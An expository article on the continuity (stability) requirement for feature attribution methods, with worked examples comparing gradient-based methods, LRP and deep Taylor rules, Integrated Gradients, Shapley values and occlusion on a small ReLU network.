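# Continuity of explanations: whether similar inputs with similar predictions get similar attribution scores

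## What the continuity requirement says

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for its contribution to that prediction. In a photograph, for example, the features are pixels. The continuity requirement is that two nearly equivalent inputs with nearly equal predictions should get nearly equal scores. Researchers use this requirement to test attribution methods, and many call it stability or robustness.

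The test exists because nobody can look up the correct heatmap for a deep network's prediction, but people can check whether a method behaves sensibly. Suppose two photographs look identical to a person and the model gives both the same label with the same confidence, yet one heatmap highlights a boat's sail and the other highlights the water. A user then has some reason to distrust the method, although the fault could also lie in the model.

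### How attribution methods assign scores

An image classifier takes the pixel values x = (x₁, …, x_d) of a picture and returns one number for each class. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate attribution with a network that labels a photograph "boat". Here f(x) is the number at the "boat" output, and Rᵢ(x) is the attribution score of pixel i. The heatmap shows the scores R(x) = (R₁(x), …, R_d(x)), with the high-scoring pixels in red. The explanation function R maps an input to its scores while the model stays fixed, and continuity is a property of R.

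Several methods compute R from the gradient, whose components, the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, measure how fast the prediction changes as pixel i changes. Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by its squared derivative. Gradient × input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value; Montavon and colleagues call it simple Taylor decomposition because for some networks it follows from a first-order Taylor expansion of f. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the pixel's actual and baseline values. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients.

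Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the prediction score at the output, splits it among the neurons of the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats the split until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron's share is called its relevance, and the total stays the same at every layer. LRP is a family of rules because there are many ways to make the split. Deep Taylor decomposition derives some of these rules by applying a Taylor expansion to one neuron at a time. Its z+ rule passes relevance only along positive contributions. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and feeds neuron k through a weight whose positive part is w⁺ⱼₖ, then j receives the fraction aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ / Σⱼ aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ of k's relevance.

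Other methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion covers a patch of the picture and scores the patch by the drop in the prediction. Shapley values, which come from game theory, add features one at a time and score each by the average change in the prediction when it is added, taken over all possible orders. LIME runs the model on random variations of the input, fits a simple linear model to the predictions, and uses its coefficients as the scores. Grad-CAM instead uses a late layer of a convolutional network (the standard design for images). It weights each of the layer's feature maps by its average gradient and adds them up to produce a coarse heatmap.

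Attribution methods are often expected to satisfy conservation as well as continuity. Conservation requires the scores to sum to the prediction, Σᵢ Rᵢ(x) = f(x). LRP has this property by design. For Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, the scores instead sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline's prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods and their axioms, lists this version as completeness. Sensitivity analysis does not conserve the prediction, because its scores sum to the squared length of the gradient. It therefore explains what would make an image more or less like a car, whereas a conserving method explains what makes it a car.

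Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same explanations, even if they are implemented differently. Gradient methods satisfy this requirement because derivatives depend only on the function. LRP may not, because its scores are computed from the individual weights.

### The 2017 statement and its measure

Montavon and colleagues state the requirement in one sentence: if two data points are "nearly equivalent", the explanations of their predictions should be nearly equivalent as well. They assume that the prediction function f is itself continuous. To measure how far a method falls short, they look for the strongest variation of R anywhere in the input space:

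max over all x ≠ x′ of ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

Here x and x′ are any two different inputs. The numerator is the L1 distance between their score vectors, the sum of the absolute differences across features. The denominator is the straight-line (L2) distance between the inputs, the square root of the summed squared differences. For example, the two-pixel pictures x = (0.50, 0.20) and x′ = (0.53, 0.24) are 0.05 apart. If a method scores them (0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3), the scores differ by 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the ratio is 0.3 / 0.05 = 6. The measure is the largest such ratio over all pairs, and lower is better.

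R stands for a method with all its settings fixed, and for some methods the scores depend heavily on those settings. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of 1/2 with the baseline (0, 0), but gives scores of 0 and 1 with the baseline (1, 0). The input and the prediction are the same in both cases. The continuity measure does not capture this difference because it compares inputs under one choice of baseline at a time.

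Because the measure mixes L1 and L2 distances, its values for images of different sizes are not directly comparable. For d features, the L1 length of a vector can be up to √d times its L2 length. A method that returned the pixel values as scores would therefore get a value of √d, which is 28 for the 28 × 28 images of the handwritten-digit collection MNIST and 224 for a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels.

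A discontinuous R causes more trouble because the ratio has no maximum. Suppose the scores jump by a total of 1 where the input crosses some line. Two inputs 0.01 apart on either side of the line give a ratio of 100, and two inputs 0.0001 apart give 10,000. Every method with a jump scores infinity, so the formula does not distinguish a method with a small jump in a rare place from one that jumps everywhere. On a finite set of test images the formula gives a finite result, but that result depends on how close together the images happen to be. Such jumps are common. Montavon and colleagues find them in both sensitivity analysis and gradient × input for a function as simple as the maximum of two numbers.

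### Grades of continuity

Plain continuity requires only that R(x′) approach R(x) as x′ approaches x, with no limit on how fast the scores may change. A Lipschitz bound limits the change in R to L times the change in x, for some finite number L. The bound is global if one L works for all pairs of inputs, and the 2017 formula computes the smallest such L. A local bound has to hold only among inputs close to a given x, and L may vary with x.

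Functions of one variable separate these grades:

| Function | Continuous | Local Lipschitz bound everywhere | One global bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| a step from 0 to 1 | no | no | no |
| √x for x ≥ 0 | yes | no, it fails at 0 | no |
| x² on the whole line | yes | yes | no |
| sin x | yes | yes | yes, L = 1 |

The square root rises by 0.01 between 0 and 0.0001, so the ratio of output change to input change is 100, and this ratio grows without limit for pairs closer to zero. For x², the ratio is 20.1 between 10 and 10.1 but 2000.1 between 1000 and 1000.1, so any bound that holds over a limited range fails for large enough x.

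For images, the difference between a local and a global bound is smaller than it appears in the table. Pixel values stay within fixed limits, say 0 to 1, and on such a range a function with a local bound at every point also has a global one. For example, the ratio for x² never exceeds 2 on that range. In practice, the size of the constant is what matters. The global constant is set by the worst pair of inputs anywhere in the input space, most of which looks like television static. Most practical estimators target the local constant because it describes inputs near the photograph being explained.

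Papers use both the strongest and the weakest versions of the requirement. Sarpong and Commey list "Lipschitz stability", with one L for all pairs, and a separate axiom of continuity, which they describe as strictly weaker; their list has no local version. *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) uses plain continuity without a Lipschitz condition. Its explanations score training examples instead of input features, and its axiom requires that as the test input x′ approaches x, each training example's score for x′ approaches its score for x. Tsai and colleagues call this "a minimal requirement on the regularity" of the explanation. It is enough for their theorem, which shows that this axiom and four others force every score to be a fixed weight for the training example times its similarity to the test input. The theorem requires the similarity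 to be continuous but doesn't limit how fast it changes. Plain continuity guarantees little to someone reading heatmaps, though, because a method can satisfy it and still produce completely different heatmaps for two photographs that nobody can tell apart.

### Which inputs count as nearly equivalent

The 2017 formula compares only inputs, an input-only reading of "nearly equivalent". *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review that divides explanation quality into twelve properties, limits continuity to small input changes "for which the model response is nearly identical". This is the matched-prediction reading. The two readings are not equivalent even if f is continuous, because a continuous function can still be very steep.

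The matched-prediction reading is fairer to the explanation method, and for methods that satisfy conservation there is a short proof. If the scores sum to the prediction, then the change in the prediction equals the sum of the changes in the scores, and that sum cannot exceed the sum of their absolute values:

|f(x) − f(x′)| = |Σᵢ (Rᵢ(x) − Rᵢ(x′))| ≤ ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁

Dividing both sides by ‖x − x′‖₂ shows that a conserving method can never score lower (better) on the 2017 measure than the model's Lipschitz constant. Suppose the "boat" score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 between two pictures that lie 0.1 apart. Any conserving method must then change its scores by at least 0.7 in total, which gives a ratio of at least 7. Under the input-only reading, this change counts against the explanation, although the model caused it. Comparing only pairs whose predictions differ by at most a small amount removes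 most of the model's effect, so the ratio better reflects the method. The same bound holds for methods that satisfy completeness, because the baseline's prediction cancels out of the difference.

Published measures differ in whether and how they match predictions. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 362 sources that propose ways to evaluate explanations, groups together 19 sources whose continuity measures compare neighbouring inputs. Some define neighbours by distance alone, either within a fixed radius or as the k nearest data points. Others include only neighbours with the same predicted label, perturbed copies for which the model keeps its original prediction, or inputs with similar logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities). A shared label is a loose criterion, since two pictures can both be classified as "boat" with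 probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99. A conserving explanation of the probability must then differ between them by at least 0.48 in total.

A model can give two inputs similar or even identical predictions for different reasons, and then an abrupt change in the heatmap may be accurate. This may be why some of the measures Dembinsky and colleagues collect divide the change in the explanation by the change in the network's internal activations instead of the change in the input.

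### What the measure leaves open

A method that ignores the model can get a perfect result. If R returns the same scores for every input, such as a bright disc in the middle of the frame, the numerator is always zero, which is the best possible value. A more realistic example is an edge detector, which responds smoothly to the picture but has no access to the model. Nauta and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and co-authors which found that saliency maps can look very much like an edge detector's output.

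A serious method can also give every input the same scores. For the linear model f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, sensitivity analysis always gives the scores 9 and 16, so its continuity measure is zero. Gradient × input gives 3x₁ and 4x₂, which sum exactly to the prediction, and its measure is 5. This is the Lipschitz constant of f, so by the inequality above, no conserving method can have a lower measure. Sensitivity analysis therefore ranks higher on continuity, even though gradient × input splits the prediction between the two features without error.

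Another weakness of the measure is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Halving all the scores halves the measure, although the heatmap looks the same once the software has stretched its colours. The measure also depends on the units of the input. If a programmer stores pixels as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and adapts the network to match, every derivative shrinks by a factor of 255. Gradient × input keeps the same scores, because the pixel values grow by the same factor, so its measure falls by a factor of 255 only because the input distances are larger. The squared derivatives of sensitivity analysis shrink by a factor of 65,025, and with the larger input distances its measure falls by a factor of about 16.6 million. A change of units can therefore reverse the ranking of the two methods. Dividing each score vector by its length removes the effect of scale but can create new jumps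 where the scores pass through zero. For example, R(x) = x is smooth, but R(x)/|R(x)| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

For text, the distance in the denominator has no obvious definition. Words are discrete, so a sentence has no neighbours at an arbitrarily small distance. Every explanation function on sentences is therefore trivially continuous, and only a bound on the rate of change is a meaningful requirement. One could measure distance by counting changed words, but then replacing "good" with "bad" is as small a step as replacing "film" with "movie". One could instead measure distances between word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model, but opposites are often close together there because they occur in similar contexts. Inserting a word also lengthens the score vector, so the subtraction R(x) − R(x′) needs a rule for which scores to compare. Dembinsky and colleagues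 record two responses in the literature: some authors build neighbours from the semantics of the domain, and one measure compares only the features that the perturbation left unchanged.

For these reasons continuity can at most be a necessary condition for a good explanation. Montavon and colleagues paired it with selectivity, the demand that the highest scores go to the features with the strongest effect on f. The usual test, pixel-flipping, records f(x), removes the feature with the highest score, records f again, and repeats until no features remain. The recorded values should drop steeply, giving a small area under the curve. In Montavon and colleagues' example, each step paints a 4 × 4 patch of a handwritten digit black. The constant disc does badly on this test because it gives the same removal order whatever the model has found in the picture. The result also depends on how the procedure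 removes features. Montavon and colleagues advise keeping the altered image as close as possible to real data, so that the network still works reliably on it. Dembinsky and colleagues count 75 sources for tests of this kind, against 19 for continuity tests that compare neighbouring inputs.

Using continuity and pixel-flipping together still leaves a gap, because pixel-flipping uses only the order of the scores. Dividing all scores by a thousand leaves the pixel-flipping curve unchanged but improves the continuity measure a thousandfold. Conservation closes this gap by requiring the scores to sum to the prediction, so they can't be scaled down arbitrarily. It also rules out a constant map, which gives every input the same scores, for any model whose output varies. It is less clear that continuity is strictly necessary, since a model that abruptly changes which features it uses would seem to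 need an explanation that changes with it.

### One property under several names

Dembinsky and colleagues trace the names for this property through earlier frameworks. Nauta and colleagues use Montavon's term, continuity. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec call the property stability, a term that later books and surveys took from them. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, lists its tests under robustness. The terms are used so loosely that Dembinsky and colleagues credit three groups of authors, including Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, with "stability" in one passage and "robustness" in another. They choose continuity to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model, which concerns whether the prediction holds when the input changes. A model can be robust in that sense even if its heatmaps change considerably.

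The same term can also mean different things in different papers. Dembinsky and colleagues include resistance to deliberate manipulation in continuity and extend it to changes in the model as well as the input, both of which go beyond the 2017 statement. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec use stability partly to refer to variation between repeated runs on the same input. This variation affects methods that draw random samples, such as LIME, and both reviews call the property concerned with it consistency. Nauta and colleagues also place implementation invariance under consistency. Their contrastivity property requires, among other things, that inputs from different populations get different explanations. The constant map fails this requirement, even though it does well on continuity.

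Sensitivity is the most confusing of these terms because it has several meanings. Sensitivity analysis is an attribution method. The axiom Sensitivity-(a), which Sarpong and Commey take from the work that introduced Integrated Gradients, requires a feature to get a nonzero score if an input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the predictions differ. Sensitivity-(b) requires a zero score for any feature on which the function does not depend. Neither axiom covers neighbouring inputs. But Yeh and co-authors (2019) used "sensitivity" for a measure of how much an explanation changes under small perturbations. A method should satisfy both axioms and score low on this measure, so "has low sensitivity" is praise in a paper that uses the measure but could be read as criticism in one that uses the axioms.

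## Why some methods jump: a worked example

Montavon and colleagues demonstrate the jumps with the function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), which returns the larger of two positive numbers. The function is small enough to work out every score by hand. They build it as a network of ReLU neurons (rectified linear units), a standard component of image classifiers. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The hidden layer has three of them:

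a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

a₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

a₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The output neuron computes max(0, 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ + 0.5a₃). At least one of a₁ and a₂ is always zero, and a₁ + a₂ equals the gap between the inputs. The output is therefore half the gap plus half the sum of the inputs, which equals the larger input.

The inputs (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01) are √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.0141 apart, and the prediction is 1.01 at both. The pair therefore counts as nearly equivalent even on the matched-prediction reading, and a steep prediction function cannot explain a large change in the scores.

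### Scores from the gradient

Raising the larger input raises the output by the same amount, and a small change to the smaller input has no effect. The gradient is therefore (1, 0) wherever x₁ is larger and (0, 1) wherever x₂ is larger. The gradient does not exist where x₁ = x₂.

Sensitivity analysis squares these derivatives, which leaves them unchanged, so its scores go from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The total change is 2, and the ratio from the 2017 measure is 2 / 0.0141 ≈ 141. The ratio grows without limit as the points move closer together. For the pair (1 + δ, 1) and (1, 1 + δ), it is √2/δ, which is about 14,142 for δ = 0.0001.

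Gradient × input goes from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01), a ratio of about 143. Its scores sum to the prediction at both points, so conservation alone does not prevent a jump. The jump also grows with the size of the inputs. Around (10, 10), the scores change by a total of about 20 when the input crosses the diagonal, whereas the jump in sensitivity analysis is 2 everywhere.

### Deep Taylor scores, step by step

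Deep Taylor decomposition starts from the output and applies the z⁺ rule once per layer. At (1.01, 1.00), the hidden activations are a₁ = 0.01, a₂ = 0 and a₃ = 2.01. The output neuron's relevance is the prediction, 1.01.

The output neuron has a weight of 0.5 on each hidden neuron, so their contributions are 0.005, 0 and 1.005. These already sum to 1.01, and the rule passes them down unchanged.

Neuron a₁ now has 0.005 to pass to the inputs. Its weights are +1 on x₁ and −1 on x₂. The z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions, so x₁ gets all 0.005. Neuron a₃ has a weight of +1 on both inputs and splits its 1.005 in the proportion 1.01 to 1.00, which gives 0.505 to x₁ and 0.500 to x₂. In total, x₁ scores 0.51 and x₂ scores 0.50.

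At (1.00, 1.01), neurons a₁ and a₂ swap roles and the scores are (0.50, 0.51). The scores change by a total of 0.02, so the ratio is 0.02 / 0.0141 ≈ 1.41.

The same steps with letters in place of numbers give the scores for any positive input:

R(x) = ( ½(a₁ + x₁), ½(a₂ + x₂) )

Where x₁ is larger, this is (x₁ − ½x₂, ½x₂). Where x₂ is larger, it is (½x₁, x₂ − ½x₁). Where x₁ = x₂, both expressions give each input half of the prediction, so there is no jump.

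The ratio of 1.41 is also the maximum over the whole domain. Suppose x₁ is larger and the inputs change by d₁ and d₂ without crossing the diagonal. The scores then change by a total of |d₁ − ½d₂| + |½d₂|. This is at most |d₁| + |d₂|, which is at most √2 times the straight-line distance. The same bound holds when x₂ is larger, and it holds for a step across the diagonal because that step can be split into one step on each side. Equality holds when d₂ = −d₁, as in the pair above.

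No conserving method could score below 1 here, because the Lipschitz constant of f is 1. A method could reach 1 by always giving each input half of the prediction. But for the inputs (100, 1), its attributions would be (50, 50), which few people would accept as an explanation of a maximum. Deep Taylor gives (99.5, 0.5) for the same inputs.

### Why the z⁺ rule fades where the gradient jumps

The z⁺ rule comes from a Taylor expansion of each neuron. Such an expansion needs a root point, an input where the function is zero, and credits each feature according to how far it is from its value at that point. Finding a good root point for an entire deep network is difficult. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) shows a reference point that looks essentially the same as the original picture but produces a dramatically different output. An explanation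 that starts from such a point would describe the network's oversensitivity to invisible changes instead of the object in the picture.

The search is easy for one neuron. It shrinks all the activations that enter with positive weights by the same proportion until the neuron's output reaches zero, and leaves the other activations unchanged. Only the activations that changed get a share, which is proportional to aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ. For a₁ at (1.01, 1.00), the search lowers x₁ to 1.00 and leaves x₂ unchanged. For a₃, it lowers both inputs to zero.

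Montavon and colleagues derive deep Taylor by assuming that each neuron's relevance equals its activation times a constant. This is an approximation in deep networks, but it holds exactly in this network because each hidden neuron's relevance is 0.5 times its activation. The example is therefore favourable to deep Taylor.

As the input approaches the diagonal from the side where x₁ is larger, the activation of a₁ and its relevance both shrink to zero. The z⁺ rule never passes on more relevance than a neuron holds, so a₁ has stopped affecting the scores by the time it switches off. By contrast, the derivative stays at 1 for any positive sum, however small, and drops to 0 as soon as the sum turns negative. The z⁺ rule achieves its smoothness by ignoring negative weights, and *When Explanations Lie*, a study of such methods, finds that deep Taylor fails a test of whether explanations depend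 on the model.

The fading also depends on the biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. Montavon and colleagues derive the z⁺ rule for biases that are zero or negative and advise enforcing this during training. The function g(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1) is a single neuron with a positive bias, and its prediction is 1.001 at both (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001). The z⁺ rule distributes all of the prediction in proportion to the inputs, so the scores go from (1.001, 0) to (0, 1.001), a ratio of about 1,416. Gradient × input goes from (0.001, 0) to (0, 0.001), a ratio of 1.41, although its scores leave out the part of the prediction that comes from the bias. The ranking of the two methods is therefore reversed on this function. Deep Taylor's continuity depends on the network as well as the rule, and it may not hold if the biases were not constrained during training.

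### Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and occlusion

Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) does not soften the jump, even though it averages the gradient along a line. The line from (0, 0) to (1.01, 1.00) stays on the side where x₁ is larger, so the gradient is (1, 0) all the way. The average is therefore (1, 0), and multiplying it by the inputs gives (1.01, 0). The other point gets (0, 1.01).

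The same thing happens in every ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies every activation by t, so no neuron switches on or off along the line from the black image to the picture. The gradient is therefore constant along the line, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input. Averaging can only help if the gradient changes along the line, which requires biases or another baseline.

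With the baseline (0.2, 0), for example, the scores at the two points are (0.81, 0) and about (0.76, 0.05). The ratio falls to 6.8, and the jump on the diagonal disappears because the line from the baseline to a point just beyond the diagonal runs mostly on the side where x₁ is larger and crosses only near its end. However, when the inputs are equal, which input gets the credit now depends on the baseline. At (1, 1) the scores are (0.8, 0), and with the mirrored baseline (0, 0.2) they are (0, 0.8).

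Computing Shapley values requires the output for every subset of features. With a zero baseline, x₁ alone gives an output of 1.01, x₂ alone gives 1.00, and both together give 1.01. If x₁ comes first, it adds 1.01 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, it adds 1.00 and x₁ adds 0.01. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a score of (1.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.51 and x₂ a score of (0 + 1.00)/2 = 0.50. These scores match the deep Taylor scores, as they do for every positive input to this network.

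Occlusion sets one input to zero and records the drop in the output. Without x₁ the output at (1.01, 1.00) falls to 1.00, and without x₂ it stays at 1.01, so the scores are (0.01, 0). At the other point they are (0, 0.01). The ratio is again 1.41, but the scores at each point sum to 0.01, while the prediction is 1.01. At (1, 1) both scores are zero, because the remaining input alone still gives an output of 1.

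| Method | Scores at (1.01, 1.00) | Scores at (1.00, 1.01) | Sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 141 |
| Gradient × input | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 1.01 | 143 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 1.01 | 143 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) | 1.01 | 1.41 |
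| Occlusion with zero | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 0.01 | 1.41 |

Occlusion and Shapley values avoid the jump because they use the values of f, not its derivatives. An occlusion score is the difference between two predictions. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the difference changes by at most 2L. A Shapley value is an average of such differences, so the same limit applies. Both methods are therefore continuous for any continuous model, however many neurons switch on and off inside it. Computing Shapley values exactly requires all 2ᵈ subsets of a model's d features, and even an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample of subsets. The estimates vary from run to run unless the program fixes the sample.

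### More layers, more borders

Max(x₁, x₂) has a single border. In a larger ReLU network, each combination of active and inactive neurons defines its own region of the input space. Inside each region, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so its gradient changes only at the borders between regions.

When one neuron crosses zero, the gradient changes by that neuron's weights multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron. This change doesn't depend on the size of the neuron's activation, so a neuron that contributes almost nothing to the prediction can still greatly change the heatmap. In the example, a₁ switches off at the diagonal, which removes 0.5 × (1, −1) from the gradient, and a₂ switches on, which adds 0.5 × (−1, 1). Together they change the gradient by (−1, 1), from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

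Depth can multiply the borders quickly. The function 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − 0.5), built from two ReLU neurons, forms a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two tents, and a third copy gives four. Ten copies in a row use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 straight pieces over that interval, with slopes that alternate between +1,024 and −1,024. Twenty neurons in a single layer would produce at most 21 pieces.

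The tents are a worst case. Their output is itself extremely steep, so the jumps in attribution scores come partly from the model. Samek and colleagues note that the number of places where the gradient of a deep ReLU network jumps can grow exponentially with depth, but this does not mean that it does so in a typical trained network.

But there is evidence that the problem is serious in trained networks. The gradient of a deep network can vary so erratically that it locally resembles white noise, an effect called shattered gradients. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with VGG-16, an image classifier, and consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" output changes much faster than the output itself, and any explanation based directly on that gradient inherits the noise. The problem also extends beyond image models. *AttnLRP* (2024), which adapts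 LRP to transformers, the architecture behind large language models, reports noisy gradients and low faithfulness for gradient × input.

### The propagation rule decides

It would be easy to conclude that passing relevance back layer by layer makes explanations continuous. It does not, because the simplest propagation rule reproduces gradient × input. That rule, LRP-0, splits a neuron's relevance in proportion to all contributions, positive and negative:

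Rⱼ = Σₖ ( aⱼwⱼₖ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ ) Rₖ

In a ReLU network without biases, the denominator for an active neuron k is simply its activation aₖ. Write the neuron's relevance as Rₖ = aₖcₖ, where cₖ is 1 for the output neuron. The activation cancels, and the relevance of neuron j becomes

Rⱼ = aⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ, with the sum over active neurons k.

So cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ. This is the chain rule for computing derivatives one layer at a time, which means cⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to neuron j. At the input layer, the score is this derivative times the input value. Using LRP-0 in every layer therefore gives the same scores as gradient × input, and they jump at the same places.

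At (1.01, 1.00), neuron a₁ has a relevance of only 0.005. Its two contributions are +1.01 and −1.00, which sum to 0.01, so LRP-0 multiplies 0.005 by 101 for x₁ and by −100 for x₂. The neuron therefore passes on +0.505 and −0.500. Adding the 0.505 and 0.500 from a₃ gives scores of 1.01 and 0. Closer to the diagonal, the multipliers grow as fast as the relevance shrinks, so the amounts a₁ passes on do not approach zero. The scores jump when the input crosses the diagonal, because a₁ becomes inactive and a₂ becomes active with the signs reversed.

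LRP-γ tames the multipliers by giving extra weight to positive contributions. For positive activations it replaces each weight wⱼₖ in the LRP-0 formula with wⱼₖ + γw⁺ⱼₖ, where γ is a number that the user chooses. With γ = 0 it is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches the z⁺ rule. In the example, γ cancels out wherever all the contributions are positive, so only the split inside a₁ or a₂ changes. The scores at (1.01, 1.00) then move gradually from one method to the other:

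| γ | Scores at (1.01, 1.00) | Ratio for this pair | Ratio as the points approach (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | (1.010, 0.000) | 143 | no limit |
| 0.01 | (0.759, 0.251) | 72 | 143 |
| 0.1 | (0.555, 0.455) | 14 | 15.6 |
| 1 | (0.515, 0.495) | 2.8 | 2.83 |
| ∞ (z⁺ rule) | (0.510, 0.500) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The last column follows the formula √2(1 + 1/γ). Any positive γ removes the jump, but a very small γ replaces it with a slope so steep that a reader of heatmaps would not notice the improvement. A method can therefore be continuous without having a useful Lipschitz bound.

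*Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend et al., 2026) supports the view that gradients and LRP both propagate backward through the network but use different rules. It describes the backward calculation as a two-player game on an extended version of the network's graph. Gradients and a large family of LRP rules, including the z⁺ rule, correspond to different equilibria of this game, where an equilibrium is the pair of strategies that the players settle on.

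### What is known about the size of LRP scores

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) proves limits on how large LRP scores can become. As fractions of the output, the z⁺ scores lie between 0 and 1, whatever the network's weights are. The paper's corresponding bound for the gradient is a product of the sizes of all the weight matrices, so it can be enormous.

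Rules that also pass back negative relevance have weaker guarantees. One common rule doubles the positive share of each neuron's relevance and subtracts the negative share once. Binder and colleagues' bound on the range of its scores again does not depend on the weights, but it is 3 × 4ⁿ⁻¹ for a network of n layers, or 786,432 for ten layers. For LRP-γ, they need the extra condition that no neuron's negative contributions exceed its positive ones by more than a factor of √γ, which is 10 when γ = 100.

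These results limit the size of the scores, not how much they change between neighbouring inputs. A score limited to between 0 and 1 can still jump from 0 to 1. For two inputs with the same prediction, the z⁺ bound implies that the scores change by at most twice the prediction. In the example, that limit is 2.02, exactly the size of the jump in gradient × input, so the bound alone would not rule out such a jump, even though the z⁺ rule avoids it.

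Binder and colleagues, who presented their work at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026, also measured how much heatmaps vary on real photographs. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they made two sets of altered copies, with added noise or shifted colours, averaged the heatmaps within each set and measured the distance between the two averages. The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* has newer figures. On the classifier ResNet-50, with sets of 25 noisy copies, the distance for sensitivity analysis is 434 times the distance for the z⁺ rule. Most of this is a difference of scale. Dividing each average by its own length reduces the factor to 1.1, and for shifted colours from about 3,600 to 2.0.

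Plain LRP-γ does surprisingly badly in the newer figures. In the 2025 preprint, the distance for sensitivity analysis on EfficientNet-V2-S, with γ = 1,000 and 25 noisy copies, was 2,218 times the distance for LRP-γ. In the 2026 supplement it is 0.9 times, so LRP-γ no longer has an advantage. With shifted colours and the scale removed, LRP-γ varies roughly three to five times as much as sensitivity analysis on all three networks in the study. A modified version, which the supplement calls lifted LRP-γ, does better than sensitivity analysis by factors of 1.7 to 3.5.

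A likely cause is division by numbers close to zero, which Binder and colleagues identify as a risk when γ is small. This problem does not arise in a ReLU network without biases, because an active neuron's positive contributions always outweigh its negative ones. Biases remove that guarantee, as do activation functions that let negative values through, so the smooth behaviour of LRP-γ on max(x₁, x₂) may not carry over to a modern classifier.

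### One function, several networks

The deep Taylor scores above belong to one particular network, and other networks compute the same function. For positive inputs, max(x₁, x₂) also equals

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂)

This version needs two hidden neurons. At (1.01, 1.00), their activations are 0.01 and 1.00, and the output passes the same amounts back to them. The z⁺ rule assigns all of the first neuron's 0.01 to x₁, because x₂ enters that neuron with a negative weight. It assigns all of the second neuron's 1.00 to x₂, so the scores are (0.01, 1.00). At (1.00, 1.01), the scores are (0, 1.01).

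The change between the two points is as small as before, with a ratio of 1.41. The largest ratio in the domain rises from √2 to √5 ≈ 2.24 but is still finite, so both explanations are good by the standard of continuity. But at (1.01, 1.00), x₁ gets about half of the credit in the earlier network and less than one per cent in this one, although it is the larger input. At (1, 1), where nothing distinguishes the inputs, the new scores are (0, 1). Swapping x₁ and x₂ in the formula gives a third network, whose scores at that point are (1, 0).

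The scores (0.01, 1.00) are the inputs' contributions when x₂ is added first. The network with the inputs swapped gives the contributions when x₁ is added first, (1.01, 0). The 2017 network treats the inputs symmetrically, and its scores are the average of these two, which are the Shapley values. This agreement comes from how Montavon and colleagues built the network and is not a general property of deep Taylor decomposition.

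Max-pooling, a standard component of image networks, computes the maximum in one step without any ReLU neurons. The original LRP paper by Bach and co-authors gives all the relevance to the largest input in the pool. The scores for the two inputs are then (1.01, 0) and (0, 1.01), so the jump returns. Montavon and colleagues recommend splitting the relevance in proportion to the inputs because this makes the explanation continuous. The scores at (1.01, 1.00) are then about (0.508, 0.502). For the same function and the same prediction at the input (2, 1), the proportional rule gives (1.33, 0.67), the 2017 network gives (1.5, 0.5) and the two-neuron network gives (1, 1).

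So the z⁺ rule violates implementation invariance even on a function of two variables, and continuity does not help choose among the results. Gradient × input gives (1.01, 0) on all of these networks because it depends only on the function. LRP-0 gives the same scores on both ReLU networks because it is equivalent to gradient × input there. Within the LRP-γ family, the setting that satisfies implementation invariance here, γ = 0, is therefore the one whose scores jump. The two requirements are still compatible. Shapley values are continuous, depend only on the function and conserve the prediction relative to the baseline, although they can take too much computation to be practical.

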